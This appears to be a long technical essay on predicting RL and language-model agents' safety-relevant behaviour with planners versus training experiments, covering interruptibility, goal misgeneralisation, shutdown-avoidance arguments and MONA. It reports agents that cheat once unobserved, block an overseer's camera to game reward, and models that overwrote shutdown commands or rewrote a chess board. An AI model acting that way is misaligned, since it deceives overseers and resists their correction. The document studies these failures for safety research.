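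In a companion environment, indifference to altered actions is harmful. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the whisky makes it act randomly most of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky when it used a Q-learning update, but learned to walk around the flask when Leike and colleagues swapped in a Sarsa update. They note that Rainbow also learns to avoid the flask with Q-learning if its updates span three steps of experience instead of one, because the longer stretch includes some of the agent's behaviour after drinking. They had switched off this standard feature so that it would not affect the comparison.

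### Which action enters the update

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that Leike and colleagues were wrong to explain these differences by whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. The paper extends the MDP with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The rule can represent a supervisor's override, a damaged motor or the effects of whisky. In an ordinary MDP, the rule executes the actions the policy selects, and several common learning objectives lead to the same policies. When the rule alters actions, those objectives can lead to different policies.

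Sarsa's update needs a next action, which can be either the one the environment executes or a fresh sample from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt call the first version Empirical Sarsa and the second Virtual Sarsa. They also study UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that varies whole policies and moves towards those with higher total reward.

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Allows for later overrides? | Allows for an override of the current action? |
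|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest estimate | no | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | a sample from the agent's policy | no | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | the one executed | yes | no |
| UH-CMA-ES | none, since it compares total rewards | yes | yes |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the same values as Q-learning if it explores everything and gradually becomes greedy. An algorithm's response to the incentive depends on whether altered actions enter its estimate of future value.

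They designed an environment to tell these cases apart. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In the simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and penalizes the agent by 3. One time in ten, the agent is placed in the setting it didn't choose, so that it experiences both.

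Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The last column of this table follows from the rewards.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
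| UH-CMA-ES | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

Three of the four algorithms earn less than 1.8, the reward for choosing reality and always completing the task honestly. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa repeatedly trigger the supervisor's veto because they estimate rewards as if exploiting the flaw would succeed. Empirical Sarsa's estimates account for the veto, so it stays in the simulation, but it still tries to exploit the flaw whenever it lands in reality. Only the evolution strategy finds the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well under observation and cheats afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here because their failures alert the supervisor to a problem with the rewards.

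In slightly modified versions of the off-switch and whisky environments, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the button alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and UH-CMA-ES pressed the button but avoided the whisky. None of the four algorithms got both right, because the property that makes a learner ignore an interruption also makes it ignore its own drunkenness.

The designer can get the right behavior in both environments by choosing what the program records. In the whisky environment, it could store the action the agent chose before the random replacement. Q-learning would then learn that chosen actions often fail after a drink and would avoid the flask, while still ignoring interruptions in the other environment. This requires the executed action to depend only on the state and the agent's choice in that state, so it wouldn't work with a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

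The results for Virtual Sarsa were less consistent than this summary suggests. The theorem requires learning rates that shrink over time, but these made learning far too slow in the off-switch environment, so Langlois and Everitt used a constant rate of 0.1. With this rate, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies during training.

### Could a planner have predicted this?

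Someone who favours exact planning can reasonably reply that the planner got the wrong answer because it solved the wrong problem. On this view, once a researcher models what each learner actually optimises, planning reproduces the differences between learners, and the experiments add nothing new in principle.

A planner can predict the target policies of several of these algorithms. Langlois and Everitt prove that the target policies of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are exactly the optimal policies of the environment without overrides. Value iteration on that environment predicts that both will ignore the button and drink the whisky. The evolution strategy's target is the policy with the highest reward in the environment with overrides, which a planner can also predict, though the strategy may get stuck in a local optimum before reaching it.

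The outer REINFORCE learner in the prisoner's dilemma fits the pattern as well. If an agent cooperates with a fixed probability $p$ for $T$ steps, it pays $p/2$ on each step and gains $p$ on each step after the first. The summed reward therefore changes by

$$p\left(\frac{T}{2} - 1\right)$$

This is negative at $T = 1$, zero at $T = 2$ and positive for larger $T$. This fits fairly well with the finding that cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step, although the calculation omits the inner learner, which keeps pulling towards defection.

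But the reply helps only if the researcher can name the learner's objective before seeing what the learner does. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for following that policy and 0 for anything else. Once the behaviour is known, the researcher can therefore always choose an objective that makes a planner match it. The match is evidence for that objective only if the objective also predicts something else.

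Someone can know a learner's objective before training if they can derive what the learner converges to from its update rule, and can check that the training run and the code meet the derivation's assumptions. Orseau and Armstrong derived this for Q-learning a year before Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow. Langlois and Everitt derived four predictions from the update rules, and the results in their simulation environment matched all four. In both cases, planning with the right objective would have given the right answer before training.

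Even then, checking the code matters, because the theorem about Q-learning does not cover a version of Rainbow that stores the proposed action instead of the executed one. A researcher who knew the theorem but not this detail would have solved the environment without interruptions, even though the learner was in effect training on the environment with them. The label "off-policy" was also a plausible guide to the learner's objective until Virtual Sarsa provided a counterexample.

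In other cases there may be no objective to plan with. Langlois and Everitt construct an environment with one main choice between three actions, in which the supervisor replaces action 3 with the poor action 2 only if the policy picks action 3 with certainty. As long as the policy sometimes picks something else, action 3 looks best, with a value above 2. Once the policy always picks it, its value drops to −0.8 and action 1, with a value of 2, looks better. No policy is greedy with respect to its own estimates, so the equations that define Empirical Sarsa's goal have no solution. A planner therefore can't be used to predict where the algorithm will end up, and one has to run it or analyse its learning dynamics.

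Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma is a different problem because it can settle on either cooperation or defection. With the same update rule, rewards and discount factor, 10 runs ended in cooperation and 20 in defection. No single objective explains why the runs differ. Predicting a run's outcome requires following the learning process, including the artificial first memory and the random exploration.

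Even a simple algorithm in a small environment can respond to an incentive in a way that has not been precisely explained. One example is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992 and takes a few lines of code. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in which the environment tends to execute whichever arms the policy makes unlikely. A reward maximiser should therefore put most of its probability on the worst arm. UH-CMA-ES put 65% there and averaged a reward of 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best arm and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE split its probability almost evenly between the best and middle arms and averaged −0.54, the lowest average of all. Langlois and Everitt say that its behaviour differs from that of every other algorithm they analysed, and they leave a precise account to future work.

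Researchers have since tested language-model agents in the gridworlds, but we have no comparable derivation for these agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the off-switch environment and requires the agent neither to disable nor to avoid the switch. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* gives its agent the layout, the coordinates and the effects of each action, but no safety objectives, so the agent must learn what is unsafe from experience. It also recasts the safety problems as realistic office tasks, such as a database migration. A planner can still compute that pressing the button is worth 67 points, but whether a language model presses it presumably also depends on what the model learned from text before it was placed in the grid, which none of the update rules above describes.

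## Predicting behaviour in new situations and larger systems

The comparisons so far put the planner and the learner in the same environment. Designers usually want to know what a trained agent will do in a different one, where the planner has an unfair advantage because it is given the reward of every state, including those the learner never visited.

Suppose that every training episode in the five-state shutdown example begins at h, so the agent only chooses between A and B. It learns to go to A, as the planner does. Then someone places it at start, where it can enter O for the first time. With the usual reward of 0.6 at O and $\gamma = 0.9$, avoiding shutdown is optimal. If O had a reward of 0.9 instead, accepting shutdown would be optimal, worth 8.1 compared with 5.85 for avoiding it. The agent's training at h would be the same in both cases, however long it lasted, so the agent would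 have no basis for choosing differently.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define it as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward there, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An agent that does nothing sensible in the new environment has a capability problem instead.

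Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns any. They trained neural networks on the game's images with PPO, always placing the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved it to random places. The agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the far end. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level. A planner that knew the coin's reward would have collected it wherever it was.

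The agents collected the coin slightly more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that a small advantage like this may just reflect skill at avoiding lava and monsters.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test. An agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of the training reward, so a researcher who checked only that it scored within 2% of the optimum could not have told which goal it had learned. That small difference in reward was still enough to change what the networks learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere in the test.

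Training needed more variety in a maze where a mouse looked for cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the cheese in the upper right corner, and the agents later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position over a larger region during training helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Two other experiments show how hard it is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned colour rather than shape. In another maze, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining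 chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

These small experiments used networks trained only on their game. They show that training on the correct reward can produce a competent agent with the wrong goal, but not how often this would happen in other systems.

### A new shutdown choice

Krakovna and Kramar turn this ambiguity into an argument about shutdown. It has five steps:

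1. Divide the states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not.
2. Collect all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action in every visited state is optimal. This is the training-compatible goal set. For CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.
3. Assume that the agent has learned one of these goals, and that each was equally likely.
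4. Put the agent in a new state where one action shuts it down for good and the others lead to unvisited states. Take any compatible goal that favours shutdown, and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The rewards in the visited states haven't changed, so the new goal is also compatible with training. But the agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly by staying on, so avoiding shutdown is optimal.
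5. Count the goals. If $n$ states allow such a swap, each goal that favours shutdown has $n$ partners that favour avoiding it, by the retargetability theorem. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside.

A state qualifies if a patient agent's discounted number of visits to it exceeds 1. With two such states, the share is at least two-thirds, and with 100 it is at least 99%.

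In the shutdown example, if all five states are new, A and B both qualify when $\gamma$ is above 1/2, so the theorem guarantees a probability of at least two-thirds that avoiding shutdown is optimal. At $\gamma = 0.9$ with uniform rewards, the exact probability is 971/972, or 99.9%, under Krakovna and Kramar's convention that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. It was 65% when the agent collected that reward forever. Most of the difference therefore comes from how the researcher models being off, and none of it comes from training.

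Training at h doesn't change these figures either. It shows only that the learned goal gives A at least as much reward as B, and the larger of two independent uniform rewards has the same distribution whichever state it belongs to. A goal drawn at random from the compatible set still favours avoiding shutdown with probability 65% or 99.9%, depending on the convention.

Step 4 needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list. The step works if training covered every action in every visited state, and someone then places the agent in the new situation. Suppose instead that the agent walked past a door in every training episode without opening it. A swap that puts a high reward behind the door would make opening it optimal, so the new goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour in training.

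Krakovna and Kramar do list six simplifying assumptions and invite others to investigate how likely they are to hold. A planner takes most of them as inputs:

| Assumption | Exact planning | Training experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns a goal | built in | can test whether one reward function predicts behaviour in fresh situations |
| Every compatible goal is equally likely | built in, if the researcher samples goals this way | can test by training many agents and comparing their choices |
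| States and actions are finite | built in | true by construction in a small environment |
| Rewards are not negative | built in | hard to test, because it concerns the learned goal |
| The agent is patient | built in through $\gamma$ | can test, since a learner may act more or less patiently than its $\gamma$ |
| The agent cannot get back to any training state | can check from the transitions | can check from the transitions and a record of visited states |

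The CoinRun results already count against the equal-likelihood assumption. The compatible set contains every possible assignment of rewards to unseen levels, including a reward for standing still halfway along, but Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different random seeds behaved consistently. Training favoured simple goals that had coincided with reward.

The conclusion about shutdown could still hold despite this, because it requires only that training be no more likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown than to produce any of that goal's $n$ partners, not that all goals be equally likely. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for a real learner, and it could fail. For example, an agent that had learned to stop when asked in many other settings might do the same in the new one.

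### Whether reward becomes a goal

Alexander Turner, the lead author of the original theorems on optimal policies, has since become a critic of using reward functions to describe what trained agents want. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argues that reward shapes a policy during training without necessarily becoming its goal. The REINFORCE update shows what he means:

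$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $G$ for the return that followed. A higher return makes the update raise the action's probability more. The formula doesn't require the network to represent $G$ or aim at it, and a designer can delete the reward calculation after training without changing how the agent acts.

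In the cheese maze, the mouse was rewarded for reaching the cheese in the upper right corner. Training strengthened whatever in the network had brought it there. That could be a tendency to approach cheese, to head for the corner, or to do some mixture of the two that varies with the mouse's position. A single reward function may describe such a mixture poorly.

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal exposition of the theorems. He called the exposition "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and said that it gives a badly unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. He pointed readers to his later work with Tadepalli, which in his view treats reward functions more realistically.

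One reply is that an agent can behave as if it maximised a reward function even if no part of the network represents one. That is true, but we can fit some reward function to any policy after the fact. To support this reply, a reward function fitted to the mouse's behaviour in one set of mazes should predict its behaviour in other mazes better than a plain description of its habits does.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the two parts of their CoinRun agents had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The critic, which estimates future reward, based its estimates on location, while the actor, which chooses actions, mainly moved right. This supports Turner's caution, since "the goal of the network" would mean different things depending on which part a researcher examined.

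Studying optimal policies can still be useful because they show what training would reinforce. Training will make shutdown avoidance more common if avoidance raises the return in situations that come up during training, the agent tries it often enough, and the algorithm credits it correctly. This holds whether or not reward ever becomes the agent's goal. Designers also keep improving their algorithms so that agents score higher, which tends to bring behaviour in training closer to the optimal policy.

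The results with 2% random coins suggest that this argument gets stronger as training covers more situations. More practice on levels with the coin at the right-hand end doesn't strengthen it, because even a perfect score on a billion of them would fit both goals. *CoinRun* describes another method for addressing the ambiguity, in which the agent keeps learning in the test levels without any information about rewards, and reports that the resulting agent generalised correctly.

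### From useful to pursued

Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization (power would help with many goals) and Goal Pursuit (many agents are likely to pursue it) applies well to this dispute, because only the second claim needs a theory of how agents acquire goals. He adds a third, much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to such a degree that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Avoiding one off switch in a grid falls far short of pursuing power to that degree.

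Thorstad's main objection to the theorems is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, so we can't predict what it will do from how many rearrangements of those values would favour avoiding shutdown, even if most would. The number would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearrangements. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each extra option adds rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but it hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

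The objection holds against the theorems on optimal policies. Krakovna and Kramar add a model of training, but they assume that every compatible goal is equally likely, which is close to what Thorstad denies. Training experiments provide direct evidence on this disagreement because they show which goals a given training process tends to produce.

Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The same theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. In the shutdown example, suppose O becomes $k$ off states, and the agent can choose which one to stay in. For an agent that maximises average reward, with independent rewards, accepting shutdown is optimal with probability

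$$\frac{k}{k+2}$$

This is one-third with one off state, one-half with two and 98% with 98. Designers could apparently make agents accept shutdown by adding enough off states.

Thorstad expects a sophisticated agent to see that the dream states are much alike and to value them similarly. If all $k$ off states share one reward, the probability returns to one-third. The probability therefore depends on which differences the agent's goal responds to, as well as on the number of states on each side. A planner will compute either answer, depending on how the researcher draws the rewards. Training agents with one off state and then with many would show how a particular learner treats the off states.

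Tarsney predicts the choices of an agent with a randomly generated utility function by comparing the lotteries its options offer, meaning the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about. If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it. Survival can fit this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

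The ranking can fail when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do. Tarsney proves this with two options, a "veto" and a "boost". When there are four possible outcomes, the veto lets the agent rule out one and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. The boost raises the probability of one outcome of the agent's choice to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

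| Agent's goal | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which option it is more likely to choose. Tarsney concludes that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict random agents' choices.

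Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, unless seeking it has large downsides or their prospects without it are already very good. Whatever an agent wants, it can do at least as well with the power to bring about any outcome with certainty as it could in any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence predicts less in a world where many parties hold power and grabbing more is risky.

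That condition concerns what an agent could do, so it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about goals. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems' goals will resemble random draws, and he allows that an agent might dislike seeking power. Researchers can imitate absolute power in a small environment by making every outcome reachable, but this can't show whether a real system will ever have that option.

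### Language models in grid worlds

Thorstad doubts that failures like the one with keys and chests will carry over to language models, which have learned from text on nearly every subject. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and leave the chests unopened, it rejected the plan as inefficient. This shows that the model can recognise the mistake when someone describes it, but not whether it would avoid such mistakes while playing.

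Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to testing it in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square. The model was not trained in the grids. It read a map made of text characters along with its instructions, and chose one move at a time. The researchers computed the shortest routes with a standard search algorithm and counted how many of the model's moves were optimal.

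The experiment used grids from 7 to 15 squares wide with six wall densities. There were ten grids for each combination of size and density and ten runs per grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. The share of the model's moves that were optimal fell as the grids got larger or had more walls. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no statistically significant difference to that share. These changes all alter the optimal policy, so the model was doing more than favouring certain directions.

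They then added a key to the grids, and in one set a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Another set had no door, so the key was useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

These numbers need baselines. The agent picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some of the 17% may come from runs in which the key lay on a shortest route. If the key is in a different row and column from the agent, two of the four possible moves lead towards it, so an error-prone agent that doesn't seek keys would score well above zero on the second measure.

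Arghal and colleagues also tested the model on grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, and on matched grids without the key. The model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and 75.5% without it. They attribute the lower rate to distraction, but with about 100 pairs of runs, treated as independent, the 4.1-point difference has a standard error of around 6 percentage points. The evidence that the key affected the model's route therefore looks more convincing than the evidence that it reduced success.

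The useless key probably attracts the model, but the effect is much milder than with keys and chests, since the model nearly always reaches the goal when the grid is simple. Thorstad is right that it doesn't abandon its task to hoard keys. But a model that can explain that a key is useless evidently won't always ignore it.

A model's moves can also differ from a planner's because the model's abilities are weak. Arghal and colleagues trained separate small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered only a coarse map, with approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A move that looks like a lapse on the real grid may make sense on the model's coarse map.

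*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate an agent's capabilities from how fully it uses them. The paper uses Blocksworld, an environment in which an agent stacks blocks, and compares the agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its capabilities. Random behaviour scores 0 and full use scores 1, so a weak agent that does its best can score as high as a strong one. A comparison with an exact planner would give the weak agent a lower score. However, the researcher has to measure the relevant capabilities separately, and a score above 1 means that the researcher underestimated them.

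### Prompts and cover stories

Arghal and colleagues gave their model one clear goal, so they could compute an optimum. Many studies of language models and shutdown instead use a prompt with two conflicting instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes a report by Palisade Research in which models received a request to shut themselves down partway through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

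A researcher computing an optimal policy for that task would have to decide what each instruction is worth. If solving the remaining problems is worth 1 and complying with the request is worth $w$, complying is optimal when $w$ is above 1. The prompt doesn't specify $w$. A model that keeps working may have put too little weight on the request, or it may have interpreted an ambiguous prompt differently from the researcher. It isn't clear that an incentive to avoid shutdown, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, is present.

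Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. They define scheming as the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that conflict with what people want. They argue that both fields relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, defined the phenomenon poorly, and attributed behaviour to intentions without enough evidence. They don't conclude that scheming is impossible or unlikely in future.

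Their point about controls also applies to comparisons with a planner. They write that perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis because randomness alone will make a model fall short of it. In one chess study, a model's "hacks" included unexpected moves that might have been mistakes. They accept the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but that is much stronger evidence than a departure from optimal play. For the same reason, a comparison with the matched grids without a key is better evidence of the key's influence than the distance from the optimal route.

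They also suggest changing the cover story. A model that wavers between finishing its work and shutting down sounds alarming, but a model may waver in the same way when it is told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better. In a small environment, the researcher can easily build this control by renaming "off" as "dessert B" and keeping all the transitions and rewards. The planner's answer will stay the same because the names are not part of the MDP, so a consistent change in the model's choices must come from the wording.

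The wording has this influence because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. A tabular learner starts with no associations to the word "shutdown", whereas a language model has learned from many texts in which people scheme to gain power or deceive others. Summerfield and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that models can imitate such behaviour. The useless key may be a harmless example, since keys in stories and games usually open something. Giving the object a duller name would test that explanation.

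If the alarming behaviour disappears under the dessert story, the original result is weak evidence that the model pursues its own survival across situations. Summerfield and colleagues compare such a model to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. But a deployed model also works from text that other people wrote, and some of it may resemble the alarming script. A model that resists shutdown only under certain wordings will still resist when a real task uses them. How often that happens depends on the tasks people give it, and can't be measured with a planner or a grid experiment.

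## Using a planner and trained agents in one study

To find out whether a learner acquired a behaviour because of the reward, a researcher needs a planner and trained agents in the same environment, plus a way to rule out coincidence.

### Setting up the study

Suppose the claim is that Q-learning agents learn to avoid shutdown in the five-state example because avoiding it earns more reward. Before training, the researcher should write down which results would count against the claim, because afterwards she could fit some explanation to almost any result. The planner might find that accepting shutdown is optimal, fewer than, say, 18 of 20 trained agents might avoid it, or the agents might keep avoiding it after she changes the rewards so that avoiding it no longer earns more reward.

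Next she solves the environment with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards of 0 at start and h, 0.4 at A, 0.5 at O and 0.9 at B. Avoiding shutdown and then going to B gives a return of 7.29, while accepting shutdown gives 4.50. An agent that accepts loses 2.79, or 38% of the best possible return. With the rewards used earlier for value iteration, it lost only 0.45, or 8%. Avoiding shutdown is optimal in both cases, but a learner with noisy estimates is more likely to miss the smaller difference, so she records the size of the loss along with the optimal action.

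She then trains several algorithms, since learners can respond differently to the same incentive, and runs each one many times with different random seeds. Including a tabular Q-learner helps even if she is mainly interested in neural networks. The convergence theorem covers it, so if it fails in such a small environment, she should suspect the code or the amount of training before she suspects the claim.

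Finally, she compares each trained policy with the optimum at every choice the agent faces. An agent that avoids shutdown and then goes to A earns 3.24, which is less than it would have earned by accepting shutdown. If she recorded only the first move, she would count this agent as a success.

### Four possible results

The behaviour is either optimal or not, and the agent either does it or doesn't. Every combination has an obvious reading and some rivals.

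| | Agent does it | Agent does not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour is optimal** | The learner pursues the incentive. Rivals: chance, a bias from initialisation that happens to match, or a different learned goal that favours the same action. | The incentive is hidden from this learner. Rivals: poor exploration, too little training, too little capacity. |
| **Behaviour is not optimal** | The learner optimises something other than what the planner optimised. Rivals: chance, a bias from initialisation, a modelling error. | There is no incentive to pursue. Rival: the agent would not have done it even if it had paid. |

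When avoiding shutdown is optimal but the trained agent doesn't do it, the simplest check is to train for longer. Starting training from a policy that already avoids shutdown is more informative. If the agent keeps avoiding shutdown, the training algorithm can apparently learn from the reward for doing so, and the original agent probably didn't explore enough to find it. If training reliably removes the behaviour, more exploration is unlikely to help, because the algorithm's updates make the behaviour less likely even after the agent has found it.

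When the agent acts suboptimally, the researcher should compare the planner's table of transitions and rewards with what the training program recorded. In the off-switch gridworld, recording the executed action instead of the chosen one was enough to change what Rainbow learned. A difference like that is an error in the researcher's model of the training run, even if both programs work as intended.

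### Swapping two rewards

A bias could also make an agent do what the planner recommends, even though this looks like the most convincing result. For example, if a program lists "avoid" before "accept", breaks ties in favour of the first item and hardly learns because its learning rate is so low, all 20 of its runs would avoid shutdown.

A second set of runs can expose this. The researcher swaps the rewards of O and B, leaves everything else alone and trains new agents. (A tabular agent trained on the old rewards would just carry on as before, since it doesn't see the reward table.) The three possible histories now have these values at start:

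| History | Original rewards | O and B swapped |
|---|---|---|
| accept shutdown | 4.50 | 8.10 |
| avoid, then B | 7.29 | 4.05 |
| avoid, then A | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Accepting shutdown is now optimal by a margin of 4.05. An agent that avoids shutdown under both sets of rewards is not responding to the incentive. This experiment uses the same kind of swap that Krakovna and Kramar use to count reward functions.

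An agent that accepts under both sets of rewards isn't tracking the incentive either, but it may never have tried B. The best reward is easier to find in the swapped condition, because it is one step from the start. Finding it under the original rewards should be only slightly difficult in such a small environment. Even an agent that still chose at random in h would earn 5.27 on average by avoiding under those rewards.

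Swapping A and B is a useful extra control because avoiding stays optimal but the agent must now turn towards A. An agent that passes both controls responds to the rewards at each of its two choices. It could still behave unexpectedly in situations outside its training.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose none of 20 independent runs ends in avoidance. The true rate might still be above zero. If each run has probability $r$ of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it in none of $n$ runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $r$ gives a 95% upper bound:

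$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 runs the bound is about 14%. By the same calculation, 20 successes in 20 runs show only that the rate is probably above 86%.

| Runs without the behaviour | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Comparing two conditions takes fewer runs than estimating a rate. Suppose three agents trained on the original rewards all avoid shutdown and three trained on the swapped rewards all accept it. If the rewards made no difference, the chance that all three avoiders would be in the original group is 1 in 20. With five agents in each group, the chance of such a clean split is 1 in 252. Ten runs can be convincing evidence that the swap matters, but they can't rule out that a sizable share of agents in either group would behave differently.

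These figures assume independent runs. A thousand test episodes by one trained agent count as one run, because they all depend on the same training. Twenty learners in a population also count as one run if parameters are copied between them, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues. If the researcher discards the worst runs or shows only the best, the bounds apply only to the runs she kept, and she can no longer say how often training produces the behaviour.

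### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines an incentive argument, a planner and trained agents. It focuses on reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor and later exploiting its absence. In reward hacking, an agent earns high reward in a way its designers would reject.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action. An overseer adds an approval score to that reward, based on how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can then follow long plans that the overseer finds sensible, but it gains nothing by preparing a hack that would raise its reward later. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal diagram. At any step, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only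 the immediate result and the scores given for it. A MONA agent can still use single-step hacks, including misleading the overseer.

In Camera Dropbox, a 4×4 gridworld, the agent is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends if a camera sees a box go in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps reduce the reward by at most 0.5, which is less than the 1 earned for the second box. This hack is therefore optimal for the reward as written from any starting position where the agent has time to finish it.

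Although the paper describes these agents as learning, the main gridworld policies came from value iteration. As in the shutdown example, the number of sweeps sets how far ahead the agent plans. One sweep gives MONA's policy, and as many sweeps as there are steps in the episode give the ordinary optimal policy. The one-sweep agent did not hack, while agents with longer horizons blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the boxes so that blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons became safe too. Because no agent learned from experience, these results are evidence about the environment and the objective.

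Farquhar and colleagues also used the planner to generate the overseer's approval. They computed the best policy for the intended reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for every further box, and used that policy's values as approval. Another theorem in the paper shows that if the approval equals the optimal future value under some reward function, the one-step agent's policy is optimal for that function. Approval computed from the flawed reward would have brought the camera trick back. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

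The study also trained neural networks in the gridworld with PPO, ten times with each method, to see whether a learner would behave like the planner. On average, ordinary training converged to blocking the camera, and MONA converged to pushing in one box. Even if none of the ten MONA runs ended in hacking, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the hacking rate would be 26%.

To test whether MONA succeeded only because its agents never discovered the hack, Farquhar and colleagues restarted training from a policy that always hacked. MONA training removed the hacking in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch had taken. This is strong evidence against poor exploration as the explanation. The paper shows the run with the highest observed reward out of three and reports that all three looked similar.

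### MONA with language models

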